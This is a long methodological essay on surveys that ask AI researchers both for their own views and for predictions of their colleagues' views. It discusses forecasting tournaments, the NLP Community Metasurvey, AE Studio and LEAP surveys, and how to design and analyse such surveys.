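Reviewers have also criticised the tournament itself. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, commissioned two reviews of the tournament's report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). It later asked the AI model Claude to compare the reviewers' suggestions with the published article. According to Claude's unverified account, *Deep Analysis*, the reviewers said that the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, that the researchers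 had not estimated how the forecasts depended on one another or carried out formal statistical tests, and that their ways of combining forecasts were not appropriate. The reviewers also criticised the lack of training for participants and asked whether the choice of experts was reasonable, whether drop-outs had biased the results, and whether seeing earlier forecasts had anchored people's answers.

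Several of these criticisms apply especially to the best fifth. The tournament's confidence intervals show how much a group's median might vary with a different sample of people. They don't account for each person's own uncertainty about AI, or for the possibility that everyone is wrong in the same direction. Teammates had also read one another's arguments and forecasts, so forecasts from 16 superforecasters provide less evidence than 16 independent forecasts would.

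The experts were an unusual group even before half of them dropped out. About 42% had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a community where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts who left may have made forecasts similar to those of the experts who stayed, but we can't assume so, and we don't know how well they would have predicted the other participants' forecasts.

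The reviewers' question about how to ask for very small probabilities may matter most. According to a comment on the announcement, a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament produced estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the format probably had less effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to such numbers or had already thought about the subject. That seems right, but the gap we are trying to interpret, between the best fifth of AI experts and all AI experts, is only about one order of magnitude, so a much weaker format effect could be just as large.

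An organiser can give the best predictors' forecasts partial weight. Suppose she sees an even chance that intersubjective accuracy identifies the people worth trusting on AI extinction. She would accept the best fifth's 0.24% if it does and the AI experts' 3% if it doesn't, so her estimate should be 0.5 × 0.24% + 0.5 × 3% = 1.6%. Even if she were 90% confident in the measure, her estimate would be 0.5%, about twice the best fifth's figure, because more than half of it would come from the 10% chance that the AI experts are right. The evidence for the measure is weak enough that an even chance seems generous, so it justifies reducing the experts' 3% by at most about half.

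The choice of whose forecasts to trust also matters less for some decisions than for others. Hadshar and the institute looked at how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the risk differed eightfold.

One of the tournament questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, so forecasters were predicting one person's opinion. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

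## Finding out what AI researchers get wrong about each other

So far, organisers have used predictions of other people's opinions to predict something else, such as an election result, or to improve a forecast. They can also compare the predictions with the actual opinions. If researchers think that half their colleagues hold a view and only a sixth do, they have misjudged their field. This comparison doesn't require waiting for an event or assuming that respondents share a common prior, but organisers do need an accurate figure for what the colleagues think.

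### The NLP Community Metasurvey

The best example comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). Of the 480 people who completed the survey, they analysed the answers of the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. These were about 5% of everyone who met that condition.

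Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements on a four-point scale with no neutral option. They then predicted what percentage of the target group would agree with each statement, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). To average the predictions, Michael and colleagues treated each one as the midpoint of its range. The table shows some of the results from the conference version, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023). The actual shares leave out people who did not take a side.

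| Statement (shortened) | Average prediction | Actually agreed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% | −30 |
| NLP should draw more on fields such as cognitive science | 53% | 82% | +29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% | +23 |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% | −22 |
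| Linguistics or cognitive science will clearly inspire one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 | 42% | 61% | +19 |
| AI could plausibly transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% | +16 |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 38% | 50% | +12 |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% | +6 |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% | +2 |
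| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 37% | 36% | −1 |

Across all 32 statements, the average prediction missed by about 12 points. The largest error was on a claim about scaling (training models with more computing power and data). Respondents expected the field to split evenly, but five out of six of those who took a side rejected it.

Researchers predicted their colleagues' views on AGI and catastrophe very accurately. 36% thought an AI catastrophe plausible, about as many as their colleagues expected. These results don't support the suspicion that AI researchers in 2022 were secretly much more worried than the field realised, at least in NLP.

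An accurate average can hide large individual errors. The average prediction of support for regulation was only six points too low, but 31% of respondents thought that at most a fifth of their colleagues would support it, less than half the real share. More confident respondents were not more accurate. The 5% who felt completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error (20.9 points), and those who felt only slightly confident had the smallest (18.5).

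### Checking that a gap is real

Predicted and actual opinion can differ even when nobody holds a false belief about their colleagues, because respondents who have no idea what others think may choose the middle range. If 37 out of 40 people did that for the scaling statement, and the other three correctly chose the lowest range, the average prediction would be (37 × 50% + 3 × 10%)/40 = 47%, as in the survey. Michael and colleagues mention this pull towards 50% as a possible explanation for many of the gaps they found. But predictions about scaling varied a lot, so respondents seem to have disagreed about their colleagues' views rather than all choosing the middle range because they didn't know.

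The smaller gap on linguistic structure is in one way better evidence that researchers misjudge each other. Half the respondents thought such structure was necessary, but the average prediction was 38%. People who chose the middle because they didn't know would have brought the average closer to 50%, so something else must have pushed it down. Respondents also predicted that a minority would agree with the statement about the most-cited systems of 2030, but a clear majority did, so choosing the middle can't explain that gap either.

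The sample could also explain the gap between predictions and answers. Respondents were predicting the views of all active NLP authors, but Michael and colleagues could compare the predictions only with the answers of the 5% who responded. Academics made up 73% of these respondents, and they were more likely than people in industry to say that private firms have too much influence on the field (82% compared with 58%). On average, respondents predicted that 61% would agree with that statement. For 61% to be right about the whole field, seven out of eight NLP authors would have to work in industry, which is hard to believe. Even the industry respondents were more likely to agree that NLP should draw more from other fields (68%) than people predicted for the field as a whole (53%).

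Researchers in Asia and the Pacific were also underrepresented, making up 8% of respondents but 26% of members of the field's main association. Even if all of them agreed with the scaling statement, reweighting the sample to match the membership would raise agreement from 17% to only about 33%, still well short of the predicted 47%. This imbalance therefore can't explain the whole gap, although respondents may have been unusual in ways that nobody measured.

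Some respondents may have had a particular kind of colleague in mind. Among women, 65% thought linguistic structure necessary, compared with 42% of men. Respondents predicted 38% on average, which is close to the men's figure, and men made up two thirds of the sample.

### Alignment researchers and effective altruists

In 2024 the company AE Studio ran two similar surveys, one of about 125 researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) and one of about 250 effective altruists. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale, first for themselves and then for "the community as a whole". AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports several mistakes about the community:

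- Most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues would.
- They expected colleagues to see alignment work and work on AI capabilities as incompatible, but most did not.
- Effective altruists predicted an average rating of 4.43 out of 5 for AI risk as a promising cause, and the actual average was 3.84.
- Only about a quarter of effective altruists agreed that the movement's shift towards causes that affect the long-term future had been good. They predicted that more than 40% would.

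Alignment researchers accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues found most promising. This may be easier than predicting when colleagues expect AGI, because people show their view of a research direction by working on it but share their AGI timelines only in conversation.

The format makes the size of these errors hard to interpret. When asked what a community "as a whole" believes, respondents may give the most common answer instead of the average. According to AE Studio, most effective altruists rated AI risk "somewhat promising", or 4 out of 5, so a perfectly informed respondent might have predicted 4 instead of the average, 3.84. That would explain only 0.16 of the 0.59-point gap. The first two items in the list are more clearly mistakes because respondents got the direction wrong.

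The result on AI risk drew a serious objection in the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. A researcher from Rethink Priorities, which runs larger surveys of effective altruists, reported that the most involved people did favour AI risk. In its data, AI risk and biosecurity were the top causes among both the more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations and the more than 800 people doing direct work on a cause. AE Studio replied that it had asked how promising each cause was, while Rethink Priorities had asked which should get resources, and that it would give the larger survey more weight when making decisions.

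If Rethink Priorities is right, AE Studio's 250 respondents may have described the community well but been unusual themselves. The 0.59 points would then come from an unrepresentative sample rather than a misperception. The metasurvey could limit this worry by checking its sample against membership records, but nobody keeps a membership list of effective altruists.

The same problem affects polls of the alignment field. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* (2026) was a response to "very different intuitions" about the community's views. The project's first stage, reported in *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, polled 14 researchers, most of whom focus on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). A reader who assumed those 14 were typical alignment researchers could end up with a less accurate picture of the field than before.

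### Guessing the results of a survey on existential risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked about 117 people who worked on long-term AI questions how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been. In one question the cause was too little technical safety research, and in the other it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. He received 44 replies. Before publishing them, he posted his methods on a forum and invited readers to predict the results.

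A few readers wrote out their reasoning. One put the probability for the first question at 4% and predicted that respondents would give a mean of 14% and a median of 6%. Another gave 20% and predicted a mean of 18% and a median of 10%. The actual mean was 30% and the median 20%, so both guessed too low. The second reader's own answer matched the median, so that reader would have predicted better by assuming that others agreed.

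The first reader expected a mean of 40% from MIRI staff, who were known for pessimism, and 7% from everyone else. The actual means were 70% and about 19%. This reader even overestimated how many respondents would come from MIRI, so the error came from underestimating how worried both groups were.

Bensinger made the opposite mistake. In 2017 he estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give the first risk a probability above 10%. Among the respondents who best fitted that description, 11 out of 19 (58%) did. He put a high probability on AI risk himself, so the false consensus effect may have misled him.

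Here too, an unrepresentative sample could explain the gap. At about the same time, another team asked 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI from any cause, including misuse. This event is broader than either of those Bensinger asked about, so the answers should have been higher, but the median was only 10%. Of the 43 people who named an employer, one worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The other team also offered fixed options, most of them low probabilities, which may have encouraged low answers. The readers' predicted medians of 6% and 10% are much closer to this survey's median than to Bensinger's results. The readers may have known the field fairly well but failed to foresee who would reply to Bensinger.

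### Questions that are too vague to show an error

AI Impacts had asked a simpler second-order question five years earlier. In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), more than half of respondents said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Because forecasts varied widely, AI Impacts inferred that researchers did not realise how much they disagreed. It asked the same question again in 2023.

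The inference is plausible but weak, because half of all respondents always fall in the middle half of the forecasts, however widely they vary. Each person also decides what counts as "not much". A researcher who expects such machines in 30 years may consider that close to a colleague's forecast of 50 years.

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, adapted the metasurvey's idea but asked 303 researchers "to what extent" others in their field shared their notion of intelligence, which has the same drawback. They also found that only 29% considered current language-model systems intelligent. Asking the researchers to predict that percentage would have directly tested whether they knew their field's views after ChatGPT's release.

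Several experts in the 2016 survey put the probability of human-level AI by 2035 at essentially 100%. Their answers contradicted the claim, common according to the blog Slate Star Codex, that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of it before 2050.

### How researchers come to misjudge one another

People learn about opinion in their field mostly from colleagues who voice their views. In the metasurvey, 18% of respondents routinely posted about NLP on Twitter, and another 58% followed the discussion without posting much. If the 17% who believed in scaling posted about it 4.3 times as often as everyone else, they would write (17 × 4.3)/(17 × 4.3 + 83) = 47% of the posts about it. A reader who judged opinion by counting posts would then predict 47% agreement, the average prediction among respondents. Michael and colleagues didn't measure who posted what, but the difference in posting rates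 needed to produce this error is not very large.

A vocal group may also have many silent supporters. AI Impacts wrote in 2016 that it was hard to tell from public statements whether researchers concerned about AI risk were a loud minority or the visible part of a larger group. When it surveyed researchers, two thirds of respondents called a well-known account of the risk at least moderately important. The amount of public discussion was a poor guide to how many researchers shared the concern, and only a survey could distinguish the two cases.

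Spending, like talk, can mislead people about what others believe. AE Studio points out that effective altruists' predictions matched the best-funded causes better than they matched respondents' own priorities. People can see large grants but not community members' private doubts, so they may mistake the funders' view for everyone's. NLP researchers in 2022 saw companies spend heavily on ever larger models, and may have taken this as a sign of what their colleagues believed.

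Silence about unpopular views makes the error worse. In the discussion of Bensinger's survey, one commenter admitted to giving unusually low probabilities when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, writes that online debate about existential risk from AI has become tribal, with name-calling, which gives people on both sides a reason to keep quiet. If people who doubt the apparent majority view say nothing, each of them sees only agreement and concludes that no one else has doubts, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

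*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reproduced the pattern with language models instead of people. In each simulated group, 80% of the agents privately opposed a policy. After a discussion in which agents went along with one another, the dissenting agents estimated what share of the others opposed it. The average estimate was 66% among agents running on GPT-4o mini and 49% among those running on GPT-4o. This shows how public conformity can hide a large majority even from its own members, but it is not evidence about how often AI researchers misjudge one another.

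### What correcting the error can change

Michael and colleagues describe three ways false beliefs about a field waste effort. A young researcher may avoid an important topic because she thinks reviewers won't value it. Authors may spend pages defending a claim that most readers already accept. Others may build on a premise they consider settled and fail to persuade the many readers who reject it.

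These results could change what researchers choose to work on. A researcher who wanted to bring cognitive science into NLP, but feared that most colleagues would object, could learn that 82% of respondents wanted more such work. She would still need a method that worked, and Michael and colleagues suspect that so little of this work existed more because methods were scarce than because researchers were hostile to it. An alignment researcher who chose only quick projects because he believed everyone expected AGI within five years would also have had reason to reconsider.

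Correcting a misperception should help most where the misperception is holding people back. In the simulation, telling agents the true level of opposition changed behaviour more in GPT-4o groups, which had misjudged it badly. Publishing the 41% support for regulation might similarly have encouraged supporters who thought hardly anyone agreed with them, but they would also have learned that they were a minority. A follow-up survey could test whether researchers speak up more after seeing such figures.

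Organisers can make the same comparison between groups, as Dreksler and colleagues did with AI researchers and the US public. A survey about regulation could compare laboratory staff, legislators and voters in this way. A legislator who wrongly thinks that voters or AI developers oppose a rule may never propose it, and that error would matter more than one researcher's mistake about another's views.

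### The scaling question four years later

The surprisingly popular rule uses these gaps to try to work out who was right, by picking the answer that more people give than respondents predicted. Respondents predicted that 53% would reject the scaling statement and 83% did, so the rule picks the same answer as the majority, that scaling up existing techniques will not be enough.

AI progress since then has given more support to the view held by the 17%. Language models improved much faster than most forecasters expected, and larger models and more data were an important reason. In 2023, Michael and colleagues noted that more training data had brought further gains and that some researchers saw GPT-4 as a step towards AGI.

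They also noted that the best models used new techniques, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback based on written principles. Developers have since added more, including training that rewards models for reasoning to correct answers. The statement was about techniques established in 2022, any important problem in NLP, and all the computing power and data that could exist this century. Nobody has shown it to be true or false as worded. But people who expected scale to take the field a long way anticipated the next four years better than those who thought it overrated.

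The rule does worse on linguistic structure. Respondents predicted that 38% would call such structure necessary and 50% did, so the rule's answer is yes. Leading language models have continued to improve without linguists building in any explicit grammar or dictionary of meanings. The statement could still be true, because it requires only that some important problem will need such structure, but it looks less likely than in 2022.

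None of this affects what the metasurvey found about researchers. If someone proved that scaling 2022's techniques would have been enough, the rule's answer would be wrong, but NLP researchers would still have overestimated their colleagues' belief in scaling by 30 points. A minority that posts about four times as often as everyone else would produce that gap whether or not scaling works.

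## Designing and reading an AI survey that asks both questions

The NLP metasurvey could show what researchers got wrong about one another because respondents gave their own opinion of a statement and predicted other researchers' opinions of the same statement. LEAP and AI Impacts, which run the best-known repeated surveys of AI experts, have also asked about other people's views, but in ways that don't allow this comparison.

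### What current surveys ask

LEAP's second-order questions are about its panelists' future opinions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes one about the weaknesses of AI systems. The organisers first asked panelists to name the main weaknesses in their own words, then turned the replies into a list that included false statements, shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In the next survey, panelists predicted what share of the expert panel would call each weakness a serious limitation at the end of 2030. The panel will judge how AI has turned out, so nobody can score the predictions until it votes. In the first three surveys, LEAP did not score anyone against other panelists' forecasts, though the organisers planned to explore this and named reciprocal scoring and choice matching as candidates.

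For a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) needed to compare AI models of different strengths but found no single suitable benchmark. It based the comparison on how a theoretical panel of experts would judge the models' economic value. Nobody can check forecasts of that judgment unless someone convenes the panel.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 question about how much respondents disagreed with the typical AI researcher, and invited those who disagreed to explain why. The 2023 survey, the latest with published results, included it again. The question still doesn't require respondents to estimate the date that researcher would give.

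Survey answers can be compared only if the organiser plans for it. The decisions below are in the order an organiser would make them, and a reader can check someone else's survey in the same order.

### Purpose and reference panel

Choosing the survey's purpose comes first because it determines what respondents should predict. The truth serum needs predictions of the share of respondents who will give each answer, pivoting needs predictions of the mean answer, and reciprocal scoring normally uses predictions of the median.

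LEAP's organisers wanted their question about rapid progress to produce a forecast they could score, while most readers wanted the probability of rapid progress. In an exchange that titotal describes, Ezra Karger defended the question with the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens but can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say. titotal replies that one number cannot separate a panelist's view of AI from her view of the panel. A panelist who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has even odds and that the panel will recognise it, or she may think that the panel votes at random. titotal recommends asking for the probability directly and adding a question that can be scored. That seems right, and it adds only one question to the survey. Organisers who call a predicted share of panelists a probability in their write-up have lost track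 of why they asked for it.

Respondents also need to know whose answers they are predicting. LEAP told panelists that the panel was 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry staff and 35% policy experts. Among the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, the shares were 22%, 20%, 22% and 35% respectively, and the published results weight each group at 25%. A panelist who thought economists were more sceptical than computer scientists could not tell which mix to assume. LEAP found only small differences between the groups, so the mismatch probably had little effect, but it would matter in a survey of groups that disagree.

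Self-selection makes it harder to predict a panel's answers. About 28% of LEAP's respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, while staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Giving effective altruists less weight made no meaningful difference to LEAP's results, but someone who predicts "the panel" still has to guess which experts accepted the invitation as well as what experts think. The simplest solution is to ask about "the people who complete this survey" and tell respondents how many people from each group were invited. To find out whether researchers misjudge their whole field, organisers should ask respondents to predict the field's views and compare those predictions with weighted results. If weighting removes most of the gap between predictions and results, the gap was probably due to the sample.

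The reference panel must also still exist when its vote is due. The Forecasting Research Institute introduced LEAP in 2025 as a three-year survey, but the median expert expects its majority vote on AGI to come in 2050. For the 2030 vote, at least, the organisers promised a substitute panel with the same mix of specialists if LEAP is no longer available.

### The number to predict, and the wording

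The question "What will the typical respondent say?" is too vague when answers are skewed. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. A respondent who predicted 5% would have matched the median but been about 11 points below the mean. For a risk question, the median is usually the better choice because a few very high answers hardly change it.

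Asking respondents to predict the full distribution of answers would show whether researchers know how much they disagree, which AI Impacts could only infer from its vaguer question. Respondents can predict the 25th and 75th percentiles of the answers instead of drawing a curve, although they must then give two more numbers for each question.

The best prediction can also depend on how predictions are scored, as titotal points out. The panelist in the earlier example, who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, should predict 21.5% if the penalty is the square of the error, as it is in LEAP. If the penalty is the size of the error, she should predict 15%, the share she expects to pick the rapid scenario if rapid progress doesn't happen. This problem is smaller when people predict the answers to the survey they are taking, because those answers don't depend on how AI turns out.

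Both questions and the write-up need the same definition of the milestone. In its post on the 2026 results, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each occupation. A footnote to the post describes AI that beats "top human performance", which sounds much stricter. LEAP's question on the Millennium Prize Problems is a better model. AI counts as having substantially assisted with a proof if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have existed without it.

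Multiple-choice answers should cover everything respondents might believe. LEAP's slowest scenario for 2030 included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. A commenter on titotal's post put the chance of that scenario's capabilities well below 0.1%, but a respondent with that view would still have had to treat it as the best match. If respondents' comments show that they interpreted a question differently, a larger sample won't fix the problem.

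### Order, length and comprehension

Respondents should normally give their own view first. Someone who has just predicted that her colleagues will say 5% may move her own answer towards 5%, and the answers would no longer be comparable with those from most earlier surveys, which asked only for people's own views. There is little evidence on the effect of order, though, because the NLP metasurvey and the AE Studio and AI Impacts surveys all asked for respondents' own views first.

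Organisers can test whether question order affects forecasts by asking a random half of respondents to predict others' answers before giving their own. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points and 100 people answer in each order, the difference between the two mean forecasts has a standard error of 3.5 points. The test will therefore detect only effects of about seven points or more.

Asking everything twice also makes a survey longer. LEAP's surveys have five or six questions, and the organisers expect them to take 30 to 40 minutes. The median expert spent 44 minutes and the median superforecaster 90, including writing explanations. The number of experts who finished fell 23% from the first survey to the second, but only 4% from the second to the third. Length may explain part of the first drop, but some people would have left a monthly panel anyway.

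AI Impacts keeps its survey to about 15 minutes by showing most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. Grace reports that in 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page, and that people answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Organisers could also ask only half the sample to predict others' answers if they plan to use pivoting, which needs only the average answer and the average prediction, but not if they want to weight individuals by their predictions.

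Comprehension is a bigger worry than length. LEAP's question about rapid progress included three and a half pages of scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what panelists had to predict. One superforecaster later admitted that he had answered a different question. The organisers dropped another question, about AI in school classrooms, because panelists had read it in opposite ways. Checks by professional survey designers had not prevented either problem.

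AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer. A second-order survey could add a practice item: "You are sure that AGI will not exist in 2030, but you expect a quarter of the panel to say it does. What share should you predict?" The answer is 25%, and anyone who enters zero has confused the two questions. If many people in the real survey give the same number for the chance of an event and for the share of colleagues who will say it has happened, they may be confusing the questions too.

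### Published medians

A respondent asked to predict a survey's median may look up the median from the previous survey. AI Impacts makes this easy because its invitations link to earlier surveys. Copying the old result is a sensible strategy if the survey pays for accurate predictions, but the resulting answer doesn't show what the respondent thought her colleagues expected.

The old result can also be badly out of date. Grace and colleagues report that the year by which machines had even odds of doing every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in October 2023. Someone who predicted each result by copying the previous one would have been off by one year in 2022 and by 13 years in 2023.

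Organisers can keep published results from influencing predictions by asking about something no survey has covered, but they then lose the comparison with earlier years. They can also collect people's own forecasts first, then show everyone the last published median and ask what the new one will be. This gives everyone the same starting point, so the predictions show what people think has changed. At a minimum, organisers should ask respondents whether they have seen earlier results. If predictions bunch around last year's figure, pivoting is unsafe because it may count this year's news twice.

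### Panel size and rewards

The number of respondents should depend on the smallest gap that would matter. With 200 people, a share near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a gap of less than about seven points between the predicted and actual shares could easily be chance. With two groups of 100, the difference between them would have to be about 14 points to meet the same standard. If leaving out a few respondents changes the conclusion, the panel is too small.

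Payment helps recruit participants. In 2023, AI Impacts offered payment to 1,003 researchers but not to another 1,003. Based on the response rates, it then offered everyone $50 for a 15-minute survey, or $200 an hour. LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey, or roughly $230 an hour at the median completion time.

Rewarding accuracy takes more care. Lehmann argues that incentives do nothing if respondents can't see how their answers affect their pay, and that organisers should score answers against the truth whenever they can. A proper scoring rule still works if it has only some chance of being applied, so organisers could draw one short-run question at random and pay well for accuracy on it. LEAP's organisers warn that large prizes for the top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. A cautious forecast may have almost no chance of winning if only the best score earns a prize.

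Several LEAP panelists skip questions because they have inside information. Pivoting is meant to recover the private evidence such people hold, so a survey that plans to use pivoting should publish how many insiders declined to answer.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Organisers who choose a method after seeing the answers can pick the one that gives the result they want. In the earlier pivoting example, the same answers could give 38%, 46% or 62%, depending on the size of the correction. The forecast dates reported by ordinary surveys also depend on such choices, as Adamczewski stressed. Before seeing the answers, the organisers should therefore publish a dated plan that states which average, weights and correction they will use and how they will treat answers such as "never".

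The plan should also state whose answers the researchers will leave out. LEAP excluded people who both averaged under 15 minutes a survey and wrote fewer than ten words per explanation, which removed two experts and 35 members of the public. It required both conditions because insiders who skip questions finish quickly. If a report gives one corrected figure and no plan, readers should ask what other correction methods would have given.

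### Near-term questions and beliefs that age

At least one question should resolve within a year, so that people outside the survey can check the forecasts against an outcome. A single result can't identify the best forecasters; Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend 100 or more questions for that. It also won't settle a disagreement about 2100. Epoch AI points out that someone who expects high benchmark scores may still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

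New AI results can make a question outdated while the survey is still open. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked experts to predict the longest software task an AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so experts who answered after that had evidence available that earlier respondents did not.

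A short survey period reduces this problem. AI Impacts' main survey in 2023 was open for nine days. Organisers should also record the date of each answer and compare early replies with late ones. If the two differ sharply after a major release, the combined median doesn't describe what experts believed at any one time.

Opinions about the long run can also shift within a year, so second-order answers need a date as much as first-order ones do. LEAP asked experts twice, nine months apart, how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. Among those who answered both times, the share who thought "technology of the century", on a par with electricity, was most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

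### A survey of 200 experts

Suppose that in January 2027 a foundation invites 800 AI researchers to take a survey, and 200 complete it. The foundation wants to forecast a milestone and find out whether the respondents misjudge one another's views on risk. The milestone is that by the end of 2027, METR will report an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a month. For the risk question, respondents estimate the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

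The organisers randomly divide the respondents into two groups of 100. Each respondent gives her own probabilities and predicts the other group's mean for the milestone and median for the risk. Her own probabilities don't affect those figures, so she can't earn more by changing them to make her predictions more accurate.

Each respondent gets $100 for half an hour. In January 2028, she also receives $50 minus $50 times her Brier penalty for the milestone forecast. For the risk prediction, she receives $50 when the survey closes, minus $10 for every factor of two by which she is wrong. If the other half's median is 8%, a prediction of either 4% or 16% costs her $10, so this rule doesn't favour people with low estimates, as a penalty in percentage points can. Respondents receive no bonus for their own risk estimates. To encourage honesty, an outside firm handles the payments, and the organisers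 never see names beside answers.

| | Milestone by end of 2027 | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of own forecasts | 35% | 8% |
| Mean of own forecasts | 38% | 15% |
| Middle half of own forecasts | 20% to 55% | 2% to 20% |
| Mean prediction of the other half's mean | 32% | Not asked |
| Median prediction of the other half's median | Not asked | 9% |

The organisers can report that the average respondent gives the milestone a 38% chance and expects the others to average 32%. A random half of the respondents predicted the others' average first. Their own forecasts averaged 40%, compared with 36% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

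The plan specified minimal pivoting, which gives 38% + (38% − 32%) = 44%. The organisers can publish this figure beside the 38%, labelled as an experimental correction. If forecasts and predictions vary about as much as in the earlier example with 59 people, the corrected figure has a standard error of three or four points, compared with less than two for the plain mean. A headline such as "Experts see a 44% chance" would be false, because the experts' average forecast was 38%. The organisers can't apply the surprisingly popular rule, because nobody predicted the share of yes answers.

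In January 2028 they will know whether the milestone was met, but not whether the correction helped. A forecast of 44% will score better than one of 38% if the milestone was met, and worse if it was not. Even if 44% were exactly right, its advantage would reach two standard errors only after about 1,100 independent questions like this one.

On the risk question, the organisers should report the median of 8% together with the range of the middle half of answers, because a quarter of the respondents said 2% or less and another quarter said 20% or more. The group's prediction of 9% was close to the median because two opposite errors nearly cancelled out. The 80 respondents who said they had seen an earlier survey with a median of 5% gave a median prediction of 5%, while the other 120 predicted 12%. The organisers should publish both figures. They can say that respondents who had not seen earlier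 results overestimated their colleagues' worry by half, but not that the risk itself is lower than people think.

There is no corrected risk figure to publish, because the plan did not include one and nobody predicted the mean. The 40 best predictors might have a median risk estimate of 6%, which is worth reporting as a subgroup result. But the evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is too weak to present 6% as a better estimate than 8%.

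### Matching the method to the purpose

The last column of the table rates the evidence that each method achieves its purpose, with the kind of question researchers tested it on.

| Purpose | Method | Minimum conditions | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast adoption, hiring or votes | Expectation or social-circle questions | Respondents can see the choices that decide the outcome, which is months away | Fairly strong for elections, indirect for AI |
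| Encourage honest answers | Bayesian truth serum | Answers in categories, a reason to misreport, and respondents who believe that honesty pays | Moderate for the promise, weak for the scoring itself |
| Choose between a few answers | Surprisingly popular answer | An informed minority that can predict the majority's mistake | Good for facts, weak for forecasts |
| Correct an average probability | Pivoting and related methods | A large panel, private evidence that is right on average, and no copying of old results | Good in coin tasks, very weak for real forecasts |
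| Reward forecasts about the distant future | Reciprocal or proxy scoring | Conscientious forecasters who cannot coordinate and have little private evidence | Promising on short-run questions, unknown for distant ones |
| Reward honest views about the distant future | Choice matching | A near-term question on which the two camps clearly differ | Weak |
| Choose whom to trust on short-run questions | Past accuracy | About 100 resolved questions | Strong |
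| Choose whom to trust on long-run questions | Intersubjective accuracy | Scoring that does not favour low estimates, and enough people in each group | Weak |
| Find out what a field gets wrong about itself | Comparison of predicted and actual opinion | An exact reference panel and a representative sample | Strong where the sample is good |
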